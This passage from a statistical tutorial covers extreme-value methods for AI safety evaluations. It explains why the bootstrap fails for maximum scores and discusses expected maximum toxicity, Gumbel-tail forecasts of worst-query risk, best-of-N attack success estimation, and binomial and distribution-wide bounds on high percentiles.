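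G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ is the tail index and the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ is zero.

| Limit | Example: share of scores above x | What settles down | Effect of ten times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull (ξ < 0) | Uniform: 1 − x, for x from 0 to 1 | n(M − 1) | Typical gap below the upper limit shrinks tenfold |
| Gumbel (ξ = 0) | Exponential: e^(−x) | M − ln n | Typical maximum rises by ln 10, or 2.3 |
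| Fréchet (ξ > 0) | Pareto: 1/x, for x above 1 | M/n | Typical maximum grows tenfold |

In the exponential case, the chance that M is at most x + ln n is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)). The maximum of scores on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, cannot have a Fréchet limit. Distinguishing between the other two limits, Gumbel and Weibull, requires an estimate of ξ, which is uncertain in small samples.

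Bickel and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap fails for all three. The distribution of resampled maxima depends on where the top few scores happened to fall, no matter how large the sample is. Averages don't have this problem because no single score dominates them. Horowitz cites a theorem by Enno Mammen that the bootstrap works for averages if and only if the normal approximation does.

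### Drawing fewer than n scores

The best-known fix is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m scores at a time, with m much smaller than n. The top score then appears in only about m/n of the resamples. The highest of m scores usually falls further short of the limit than the highest of n, so the evaluator must scale down the observed shortfalls before adding them to M. For uniform scores, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, so the scaling factor is m/n.

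Subsampling, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano introduced in 1994, draws the m scores without replacement. As Horowitz points out, each subsample is therefore itself a random sample of size m from the population, whereas an ordinary resample contains repeats. In their paper on *moonboot*, a software package for these methods, Dalitz and Lögler (2025) summarize the conditions: the estimate's distribution must stabilize after rescaling, the evaluator must know the rescaling rate, and m must grow with n while m/n shrinks to zero.

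The rate depends on the shape of the tail, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. Suppose the scores thin out towards θ, so that the share above x is (1 − x/θ)². The shortfall is then proportional to 1/√n, and the correct shrinking factor is √(m/n).

The coverage can be calculated exactly. Let c be the shrinking factor and K the k-th highest score, where the 2.5% cutoff falls. The interval runs from M to M + c(M − K), and it contains θ when (θ − M)/(θ − K) is at most r = c/(1 + c). This happens with probability 1 − (1 − r)^(k−1) for uniform scores and 1 − (1 − r²)^(k−1) for the thinning scores. The table applies these formulas to 300 prompts, with resamples of 300, 45 (about 300^(2/3)) and 17 (about √300) drawn with replacement.

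| Resample size m | Resamples containing the top score | K | Coverage, uniform scores | Coverage, thinning scores, correct factor | Coverage, thinning scores, factor m/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 63.3% | 4th highest | 87.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 45 | 14.0% | 24th highest | 96.0% | 84.5% | 32.6% |
| 17 | 5.5% | 59th highest | 95.9% | 88.8% | 15.4% |

The repair works well when scores are uniformly distributed, but it does much worse than the ordinary bootstrap when scores become sparser near the maximum and the wrong factor is used.

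The table also shows why m is hard to choose with a few hundred prompts. When m is large, the top score appears in too many resamples. When m is only 17, the interval for the worst possible score depends on the 59th-highest of 300, which may be a poor guide to the extreme tail. A million prompts would ease both problems. With m = 1,000, only about 0.1% of resamples would contain the top score, and K would still be in the top 0.4% of the sample.

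Bickel and colleagues simulated the effect of m at realistic sample sizes. With 100 observations, their nominal 90% bound covered the true value 75% of the time with the ordinary bootstrap, 82% with m = 40 and 87% with m = 16. With 400 observations and m = 80, coverage was 86%.

Some methods choose the resample size m from the data. Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, study a rule that tries a sequence of shrinking sizes and picks the size at which the bootstrap distribution changes least from one size to the next. For 300 prompts and the usual ratio of 0.75 between successive sizes, the sizes would be 300, 225, 169, 127 and so on. Dalitz and Lögler tested this rule on the uniform maximum and three other estimators. Coverage approached 95% as samples grew, but the chosen m varied widely from sample to sample. A competing rule, which picks the m where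 the interval's endpoints are most stable, never reached the stated coverage in their simulations.

Estimating the rescaling rate from the data is no easier. For the uniform maximum, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n^β with β = 1, but with 100 observations Dalitz and Lögler's estimates of β averaged 0.68 or 0.96, depending on the trial resample sizes. They recommend finding the rate another way, for example by simulation, which requires a model of the tail.

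### Smoothed and parametric bootstraps

A smoothed bootstrap adds a little random noise to each redrawn score, so resamples can exceed M and exact ties disappear. Bickel and colleagues report that this works for a limit like the uniform one, where scores do not thin out, provided the noise shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows. For the general extreme value problem, the smoothed distribution would need a tail of the right shape, and they say it is not obvious how to achieve this.

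Removing the ties is not enough to fix the bootstrap. *Inconsistency of Bootstrap* (Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe, 2010) studies a different estimator on which the ordinary bootstrap fails, the Grenander estimator of a decreasing density. Resampling from the fitted density produces no ties, but it also failed. Resampling from a smoothed version of the fit worked, and so did the m-out-of-n bootstrap.

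A parametric bootstrap draws new samples from a fitted model instead of from the data. If the scores are uniform, the evaluator can draw samples of 300 from a uniform distribution between 0 and M, and the ratio M*/M will have the same distribution as M/θ. Since M/θ is below t with probability t^300, a 95% interval for θ runs from M to M/0.05^(1/300), or 1.01M. The interval is this narrow because it relies on the assumed model. If the scores thin out as in the table, the same interval contains θ only when M is within 0.994% of it, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.00994²)^300, or 2.9%. Analysts often fit more flexible models to the top scores, such as the generalized Pareto distribution, but these still extrapolate beyond the data.

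### Maxima of blocks

Another approach uses the highest score from each of many small blocks of prompts instead of the single highest score overall. An evaluator could divide 300 prompts into 30 blocks of 10, take the highest score in each and fit the generalized extreme value distribution to the 30 results. These results show how bad the worst of 10 prompts tends to be, and the evaluator can use the fitted curve to extrapolate to rarer events.

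Bücher and Staud prove that the ordinary bootstrap works here if it redraws whole block maxima, under conditions that include growing blocks. An estimate such as a fitted curve depends on all the maxima, so no single score determines it. They also study overlapping blocks (observations 1 to 10, 2 to 11 and so on), which use the data more efficiently. Redrawing the maxima of these blocks in the obvious way makes the estimate look more precise than it is. To avoid this, they cut the data into stretches two or three blocks long, join the ends of each stretch to form a circle, take the maxima of the overlapping blocks around it, and redraw whole stretches.

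Even a bootstrap that works in the limit can have poor coverage in practice. Bücher and Staud simulated 50 to 100 blocks of 365 observations, similar to decades of daily weather records, and estimated the level that one block in 100 exceeds. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was mostly below 95%. To correct this, they had to widen the intervals by a factor of roughly 2.48 − 0.01 × (number of blocks) + 0.68ξ, which is 1.98 for 50 blocks and ξ = 0. The smallest of these simulations had 18,250 observations, about 60 times as many as a 300-prompt evaluation.

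*Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) extends the circular method to estimates that use the two highest values in each block. In 100 simulated runs of one heavy-tailed time series, the bootstrap errors closely resembled the real ones. Prompts, unlike weather data, usually have no natural order, so the estimate depends on an arbitrary one, because shuffling the evaluation set changes the block maxima.

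### Expected maximum toxicity

An early AI safety metric, expected maximum toxicity, was built on resampled maxima. It is the average highest toxicity score among a given number of generations. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reported it for GPT-2, GPT-3 and three other models, using scores from Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the 2020 prompts to test GPT-2 again.

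Gehman and colleagues calculated the metric in two ways. For the prompted version, they sampled 25 generations per prompt, took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these maximums. GPT-2 scored 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. This method involves no resampling, so it has no resampling bias. The 0.22 printed beside the 0.51 is the standard deviation across prompts, not a margin of error. With 77,272 non-toxic prompts, the standard error is 0.22/√77,272, or 0.0008, if the prompts are independent.

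Every model must have the same number of generations, because the metric rises with that number, as *Aya Model* (2024) notes. Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 generations per prompt for PPLM, a slow detoxification method that had the lowest score on non-toxic prompts (0.32, against 0.37 for the runner-up). If that score is a maximum over 10 generations, some of PPLM's lead may come from having fewer generations.

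For the unprompted version, RealToxicityPrompts used a pool of 10,000 generated texts per model. For each n up to 10,000, it drew n texts from the pool with replacement, recorded the highest toxicity score, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.65 for 100 generations. The expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 generations for all five models and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

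This procedure is biased downward when n is close to the size of the pool, because many of the draws are repeats, which cannot raise the maximum. The expected number of different texts among n draws is 10,000 × (1 − 0.9999^n):

| Draws from the pool of 10,000 | Expected number of different texts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 |

The figure for 10,000 generations is therefore an average maximum over about 6,300. The results for 100 and 1,000 are barely affected. The bias at 10,000 is also limited in absolute terms for most of these models, since they had already passed 0.9 on a scale that stops at 1.

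Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this bias is never upward. They were studying the same estimator in another setting, where researchers report the best result from a number of training runs. For a pool of B scores, the average over all possible resamples of size n is

Σ X₍ᵢ₎ [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n],

where X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score. When n = B and B is large, the highest score gets a weight of 63%, the second-highest 23% and the third-highest 9%. The estimate is then below the observed maximum unless the scores are tied. Yet the observed maximum is itself an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum of B scores.

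Drawing without replacement removes the bias, but at n = B every draw is the whole pool, so the resamples don't vary and can't be used to build an interval. Percentile intervals from the usual draws with replacement also have poor coverage. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with pools of 50 scores, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals had fallen to about 70% by n = 20.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defend the biased estimator in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. In their simulation with pools of 30 scores, it had a lower mean squared error than the unbiased one because it varied less between samples. It also picked the wrong model less often when comparing two. These results are a good reason to use it for ranking models. For a safety claim, the direction of the error matters more, because the bias makes the worst output look milder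 than it is. An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by keeping n to at most a tenth of the pool, so that repeats make up no more than about 5% of the draws.

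## Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from 1,000 or fewer

Resampling cannot estimate a maximum over more responses than the evaluator has collected. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 queries from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000.

### Why a probability carries more information than a pass

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 queries in an evaluation. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, which still allows about 270 failures in a deployment of 90,000 queries. The model would probably pass all 1,000 whether every query had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure or the riskiest had a one-in-10,000 chance. Elicitation probabilities, which measure the chance of failure on each query, distinguish these two cases. The way they rise from ordinary queries to the riskiest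 also gives some indication of what a larger set would contain.

Measuring a one-in-a-billion chance by sampling is impractical, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculate the probability of one specific harmful output. They multiply the probabilities that the language model assigns to each successive token of that output, which doesn't require generating any responses.

They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

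- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two hypothetical deployments of 90,000 queries show how far these can diverge:

| Metric | Every query at 1 in 100,000 | One query at 90%, the rest at zero |
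|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 59% | 90% |

In the first deployment, no single query looks dangerous, but a failure somewhere is more likely than not.

### The Gumbel-tail method

All three forecasts use the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. When n is larger than the evaluation set, this quantile lies beyond the data, and the method extrapolates to it:

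1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, and 50% becomes 0.37.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest, which is about i/(m + 1) for m evaluation queries.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
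4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line is straight if the scores have an exponential tail, which is the Gumbel case of the extreme value theorem. Jones and colleagues assume this case, partly by analogy with the regular way in which a model's log-loss falls during training. In terms of probabilities, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this hypothetical example with 1,000 evaluation queries, the factor is two-thirds:

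| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Evaluation |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 90,000 | −1.43 | 1.5% | Forecast |

The highest probability in the evaluation is about one in 10,000, but the forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries is 150 times higher.

### How accurate the forecasts were

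Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all made by Anthropic, where most of the authors work. They split each topic's queries into evaluation sets and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores.

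Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The log-normal method fits a normal curve whose shape depends mostly on typical queries, which can be a poor guide to the extreme ones.

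If the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least (1.67 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

An appendix table gives the errors for each evaluation size, including 200 queries. Averaged over the nine deployment sizes, they are:

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error (orders of magnitude) | As a factor | Log-normal error (orders of magnitude) |
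|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 |

The Gumbel-tail method benefits much more from extra queries. It always uses the ten highest scores, which are the top 10% of a 100-query set but the top 1% of a 1,000-query set, where the tail is more likely to be straight.

The effect of deployment size is less clear. Jones and colleagues write that errors grow with deployment size, but for three of the four evaluation sizes, the Gumbel-tail error is smaller at 90,000 queries than at 10,000. This may be noise, because a pool of 100,000 queries yields up to nine separate test sets with 10,000 deployment queries each but only one with 90,000. With 19 topics and four models, that gives at most 76 forecasts at the largest size.

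Behaviour frequency was easier to forecast. Individual Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by an average of 0.80 orders of magnitude, a factor of about six, against 3.7 for the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error halved to 0.38. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which queries were in the evaluation set, and a developer with only one set can't reduce that error by averaging. For aggregate risk, Gumbel-tail forecasts from 1,000 queries missed by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5 for the log-normal method.

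### What a developer could claim

A developer who forecasts a worst-query risk of 1.5% might claim that no query in the deployment will exceed 1.5%. Based on the record above, such claims would be false about a third of the time. Adding a tenfold margin changes the claim to "no query will exceed 15%", which would be false at most 28% of the time, since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

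The published averages do not show how large a margin would make the claim true 95% of the time. Finding that margin requires the distribution of the errors, especially the size of the worst underestimates. Even then, the margin would apply only to queries and models like those tested.

Without fitting a tail, the developer can still use the rule of three to claim that at most 0.3% of the population has an elicitation probability above the highest one observed. This is the same bound as for 1,000 passes, but it now applies to a measured elicitation probability, such as one in 10,000.

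Angell and colleagues also forecast without fitting a tail. They estimate the share F of evaluation queries whose elicitation probability is at or below a threshold, and calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it as 1 − Fⁿ. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased queries, they closely predicted the results for the other 70%, but that deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 new ones, the formula would give almost 100% for a threshold that one evaluation query exceeded (1 − 0.999^90,000) and zero for a threshold that none exceeded.

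### Proxies and unrepresentative queries

The main results concern the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence. The model can give the same information in many other words, so a harmful answer is more likely than that sentence, possibly by a large and varying factor. An accurate forecast for the sentence is evidence that the extrapolation works, but it doesn't estimate how likely a harmful answer is.

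Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a keyword anywhere in the response. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. But the largest deployment was 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were much higher, which limits how much a forecast can overestimate them. If the true value is 50%, for example, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of two.

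Sampling also adds noise that pushes up the highest estimates. Suppose that 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 responses to each. Each query has a 0.34% chance of producing five or more failures, so there is a 97% chance that at least one query has an estimated probability of 5% or higher. A line through the ten highest estimates would then reflect only sampling noise, because the queries all have the same true probability.

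Every forecast also assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts when the populations differ, and they note that users may adapt to the model. Even with a single population, a small evaluation set can lack a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is especially risky, a set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none (0.9999^1,000), while a deployment of 90,000 is almost certain to contain some. When the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores carry little information about these risky queries.

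This seems to be a problem in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

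### The straight-line assumption

Schwarzer and Niekum also separate the forecast's error into noise, the effect of a curved tail, and the effect of missing a rare kind of query. The line under-predicts if the tail is heavier than exponential and over-predicts if it is lighter.

Fitting ten points this way makes the forecast too high on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. For an evaluation of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 90,000, their large-sample formula implies that the average forecast would be about right for a deployment of 400,000. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases. The forecasts for the toxic prompts were still too low, so the bias is not a dependable safety margin.

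Assuming a straight line greatly reduces the data needed. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, calculate how many samples it takes to estimate a small probability p to a given relative accuracy. Simple counting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p. If the distribution is known to be exponential, the number grows only with the square of log(1/p). But when they also had to estimate the shape of a heavy tail, extrapolation needed more samples than counting for probabilities down to about one in a million.

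The choice of distribution can also matter more than the data. In one example with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

### How wide a confidence band would be

Jones and colleagues give no interval with their forecasts and list uncertainty estimates as future work. The usual error bars for a fitted line would be wrong because they assume independent errors, whereas sorted scores are correlated and tend to fall near a straight line. The bootstrap isn't safe either, because the line depends on only ten extreme scores, which cause the same problem for the bootstrap as the maximum does.

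If the tail is exactly straight, a band can be derived from the ten scores, because the amounts by which the nine highest exceed the tenth behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution. The mean of that distribution is the tail's slope, which is the rise in score each time queries become e (about 2.72) times rarer. Eighteen times the average excess, divided by the true slope, follows a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, which lies between 8.23 and 31.53 with 95% probability. The true slope is therefore between 18/31.53 = 0.57 and 18/8.23 = 2.19 times the average excess, with 95% confidence.

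In the worked example, the tenth-highest score is −2.63, and we can take the average excess to be 0.176, the slope of the line. Going from one query in 100 to one in 90,000 makes queries 900 times rarer, which is ln 900 = 6.80 steps of the slope:

| Slope | Score at one in 90,000 | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 × 0.176 | −1.94 | 0.09% |
| 0.176 | −1.43 | 1.5% |
| 2.19 × 0.176 | −0.01 | 37% |

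A forecast of 1.5% therefore has a band from 0.09% to 37%. The full band would be wider, because this calculation assumes the tenth-highest score is exactly the one-in-100 level and leaves out random variation in which 90,000 queries arrive. It also doesn't account for a curved tail or a kind of query missing from the evaluation set.

Fitting the line to the top 50 scores instead of the top ten would narrow the range for the slope to between 0.77 and 1.35 times the estimate, but the tail would then have to be straight over the top 5% of queries instead of the top 1%. A better method of fitting the same ten points would help less. For an evaluation of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that changing the method could reduce the mean squared error from noise by at most about half.

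### Repeated attempts at the same requests

A related forecast keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts at each. The right-hand column of the Olmo table in the section on failure rates shows a metric of this kind, the share of requests with at least one failure in 10,000 responses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the share for 1,000 attempts per request from 100.

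The simplest prediction inserts each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as one that can never fail, so the total tends to be too low. Feng and colleagues instead assume that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests. The number of failures per request then has a beta-binomial distribution, and they choose the parameters α and β that make the observed counts most likely. If A(N) is the share of requests with at least one failure in N attempts, the model implies that, for large n and N,

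1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of requests have not failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the model predicts that 0.4 × 0.1^0.3 = 20% will not have failed after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with 12 combinations of prompting method, model and judge, using 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. Their predictions missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The 1.7 reported by Jones and colleagues is in orders of magnitude, so it cannot be compared with the 1.66. Feng and colleagues also extrapolate only tenfold and to the same requests, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for up to 900 times as many new queries.

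Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used the beta-binomial model for such predictions in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The common alternative is to fit a straight line to the success rates for small numbers of attempts on a logarithmic scale. They explain that this does badly with little data because the points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also become straight only beyond the measured range.

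The beta-binomial forecast relies on the shape of the distribution of failure rates near zero, where 100 attempts reveal little. A request that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100, so it usually can't be told apart from one that never fails. Under the beta model every request eventually fails, so if some never do, the true curve levels off below 100% while the forecast keeps rising. The beta model passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining errors tend to be underestimates, the more dangerous direction for a safety claim.

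The published confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in α and treats A(n) as known. If the 159 requests are a sample from a wider population, an observed A(100) of 60% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/159) = 7.6 percentage points. In the example above, the formula multiplies that margin by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts would be uncertain by about 3.8 points either way even if α were known exactly.

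## The 99th percentile of a few hundred scores

The worst of 90,000 queries lies far outside the range of an evaluation of 1,000, so forecasting it requires a model of the tail. An evaluator can bound the 99th percentile without one, because it lies just inside the range of a few hundred scores. By the rule in the first section, the 99th percentile of 300 scores is the 297th in rising order, or the fourth-highest. Calculating error bars is harder than finding this estimate, because so few scores lie near it.

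### The standard error depends on the density

Let q be the population's quantile at level p, so that p = 0.99 for the 99th percentile. In a sample of n scores, the share at or below q varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by f(q), the density of the population's scores at q, converts this error in the share into an error in the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

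Where scores are sparse, a small error in the share of scores below a given score corresponds to a large error in the score. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The density is then 0.5 at the median and 0.01 at the 99th percentile. With 300 prompts, dividing the standard error of the share by the density gives a standard error for the score of 0.0289/0.5 = 0.06 at the median and 0.0057/0.01 = 0.57 at the 99th percentile, about ten times as large.

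In practice the evaluator has to estimate the density too, usually by kernel smoothing, which counts the scores near q and gives closer ones more weight. In the exponential example, about 156 of the 300 scores should fall within half a unit of the median, but only about three within half a unit of the 99th percentile. By chance a sample could easily have one or six there, and the error bars would be six times as wide with one as with six.

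The interval's coverage depends largely on the density estimate. With the true density, the 95% interval is the fourth-highest score plus or minus 1.126. It misses q if three or fewer scores exceed q − 1.126, or if four or more exceed q + 1.126. The population shares above those two points are 3.08% and 0.32%, so by the binomial distribution each kind of miss has a probability of 1.7%, and coverage is 96.6%. If the density estimate is twice the true value, the interval is half as wide, the miss probabilities rise to 22.7% and 9.4%, and coverage falls to 68%.

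The same variance term appears in *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on financial losses by Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2020). They warn that the normal approximation may be poor when the quantile is very extreme and the sample size is moderate. The formula does not apply to a judge with only five possible scores, because such scores have no density.

### An interval between two ordered scores

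A second method uses a count and doesn't require the density. Let A be the number of sampled scores above q. For the 99th percentile, each prompt has a 1% chance of scoring above q, so A is binomial with n trials and probability 0.01. The highest score is above q if A is at least 1, the second-highest if A is at least 2, and so on. An interval from the ninth-highest score to the highest contains q when A is between 1 and 8. Its coverage is the binomial probability that A falls in that range, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

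The simplest upper bound is the highest score, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. It falls below the true quantile with probability pⁿ, so 95% confidence requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln p. An equal-tailed two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05.

| Percentile | Prompts needed for a 95% upper bound | Prompts needed for an equal-tailed 95% interval |
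|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 | 72 |
| 99th | 299 | 368 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 3,688 |

With fewer prompts than this, no observed score is high enough to serve as the upper limit. An evaluation of 200 prompts has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing no score above the 99th percentile, so its maximum is an upper bound with only 87% confidence.

At the minimum sizes, the interval is valid but wide. With 368 prompts, it runs from the ninth-highest score to the highest and has 96.2% coverage. For exponential scores with a mean of 1, the average distance between those two scores is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72, more than half the 99th percentile, which is ln 100 = 4.61. The upper limit is also the score of a single response, the worst in the evaluation, so if the judge scored that response wrongly, the limit is wrong.

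### The bootstrap on the same 300 scores

The percentile bootstrap interval also runs between two ordered scores, so its coverage can be calculated exactly. In a resample of 300, the fourth-highest score equals the original maximum only if the maximum is drawn at least four times. This happens in 1.9% of resamples, less than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the upper limit is the second-highest score. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is the ninth-highest. The interval contains the true 99th percentile when A is between 2 and 8.

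| Prompts | Method | Interval | Coverage | Whole interval below the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Percentile bootstrap | 9th-highest to 2nd-highest | 79.9% | 19.8% |
| 300 | Binomial | 8th-highest to highest | 93.9% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | Percentile bootstrap | 19th-highest to 6th-highest | 92.7% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | Binomial | 18th-highest to 4th-highest | 97.6% | 1.0% |

These figures hold for any continuous score. In about one evaluation in five with 300 prompts, the bootstrap makes the model look safer than it is. The binomial interval also falls slightly short of 95% at that size, because it needs at least 368 prompts to reach that level. By 1,000 prompts the bootstrap is much closer to its stated level, although most of its misses still make the model look safer than it is.

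### When the bootstrap is valid for high quantiles

In *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020) prove that the ordinary bootstrap gives valid intervals for high quantiles in large samples. The bootstrap still fails for the single highest score, which is a different kind of estimate from those the theorem covers.

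Their estimate uses the top k + 1 scores. It starts from the lowest of these, b, and extrapolates upwards:

estimated quantile = b + a(d^ξ − 1)/ξ

Here a is the estimated spread of the scores above b, ξ is the estimated tail index, and d is how many times rarer scores above the target are than scores above b. For example, with 300 prompts and k = 30, about 10% of the population lies above b, so d is 100 for the 99.9th percentile. When ξ is zero, the fraction becomes ln d.

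The proof requires k to grow without limit as the sample grows, while k/n shrinks to zero. The maximum depends on a single score, but when k is large, each of the top scores affects the estimate only slightly, and resampling imitates the real variation well. The theorem also covers b on its own, without extrapolation. The 99th percentile of 300 scores is the fourth-highest, so k is only 3, which helps explain the 79.9% coverage.

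The theorem doesn't specify how large k must be. Litvinova and Silvapulle applied the method to 2,156 Danish fire insurance claims and found the estimates stable for k between 45 and 105, or roughly the top 2% to 5% of claims. The same shares of 300 prompts would be 6 to 15 scores. Using more would include more ordinary scores, which may provide little information about the tail.

Their simulations used samples of 200 and 1,000 from nine distributions:

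- five heavy-tailed: three Student's t and two Fréchet
- two light-tailed: the normal and an exponential
- two with an upper limit, both beta distributions

Each interval came from 1,000 resamples. Coverage was measured for the probability of exceeding a known high score. Estimating a percentile is the reverse problem, but it relies on the same fitted tail. The true probabilities were 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.025% for samples of 1,000, and 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.25% for samples of 200.

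The paper plots coverage only for samples of 1,000 and a probability of 0.05%. Litvinova and Silvapulle describe the bootstrap's coverage as "reasonably close to the nominal level" by the standards of similar studies. The bootstrap beat the asymptotic interval for most distributions, with the largest advantage for light tails, and did about as well for some Fréchet cases. The study also included samples of 200 observations, but the paper leaves those results to a working paper.

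They also note that the m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling, the usual fixes when the ordinary bootstrap fails for the sample maximum, are generally valid for these tail estimates but do not seem to perform well in finite samples.

### A band around the whole distribution

An interval for the 99th percentile covers only that percentile. An evaluator who looks at the scores and then decides to report the 95th percentile, or the average of the worst 5%, needs a guarantee that holds for all of these at once. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, provide one in three steps:

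1. Compute a lower limit on the share of the population at or below each observed score, such that all the limits hold together with 95% probability.
2. Read the limits in the other direction. If at least 97% of the population scores 0.8 or below, the 97th percentile is at most 0.8.
3. To bound the CVaR, average these upper limits over the worst 5%, or whatever share is of interest. Above the highest percentile that the data can bound, use the maximum possible score.

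The simplest band comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For n prompts, the probability that the observed share at or below a score exceeds the true share by more than ε at one or more scores is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 7.1 percentage points for 300 prompts.

The DKW band has the same margin at every score, although shares near 100% vary much less between samples than shares near 50%. With 300 prompts, the band guarantees only that at least 92.9% of the population scores no higher than the observed maximum. For any higher percentile, and for the average of the worst 5%, the bound is the top of the scale regardless of the observed scores. The DKW band needs 14,979 prompts for the highest observed score to bound the 99th percentile, fifty times as many as the binomial method needs.

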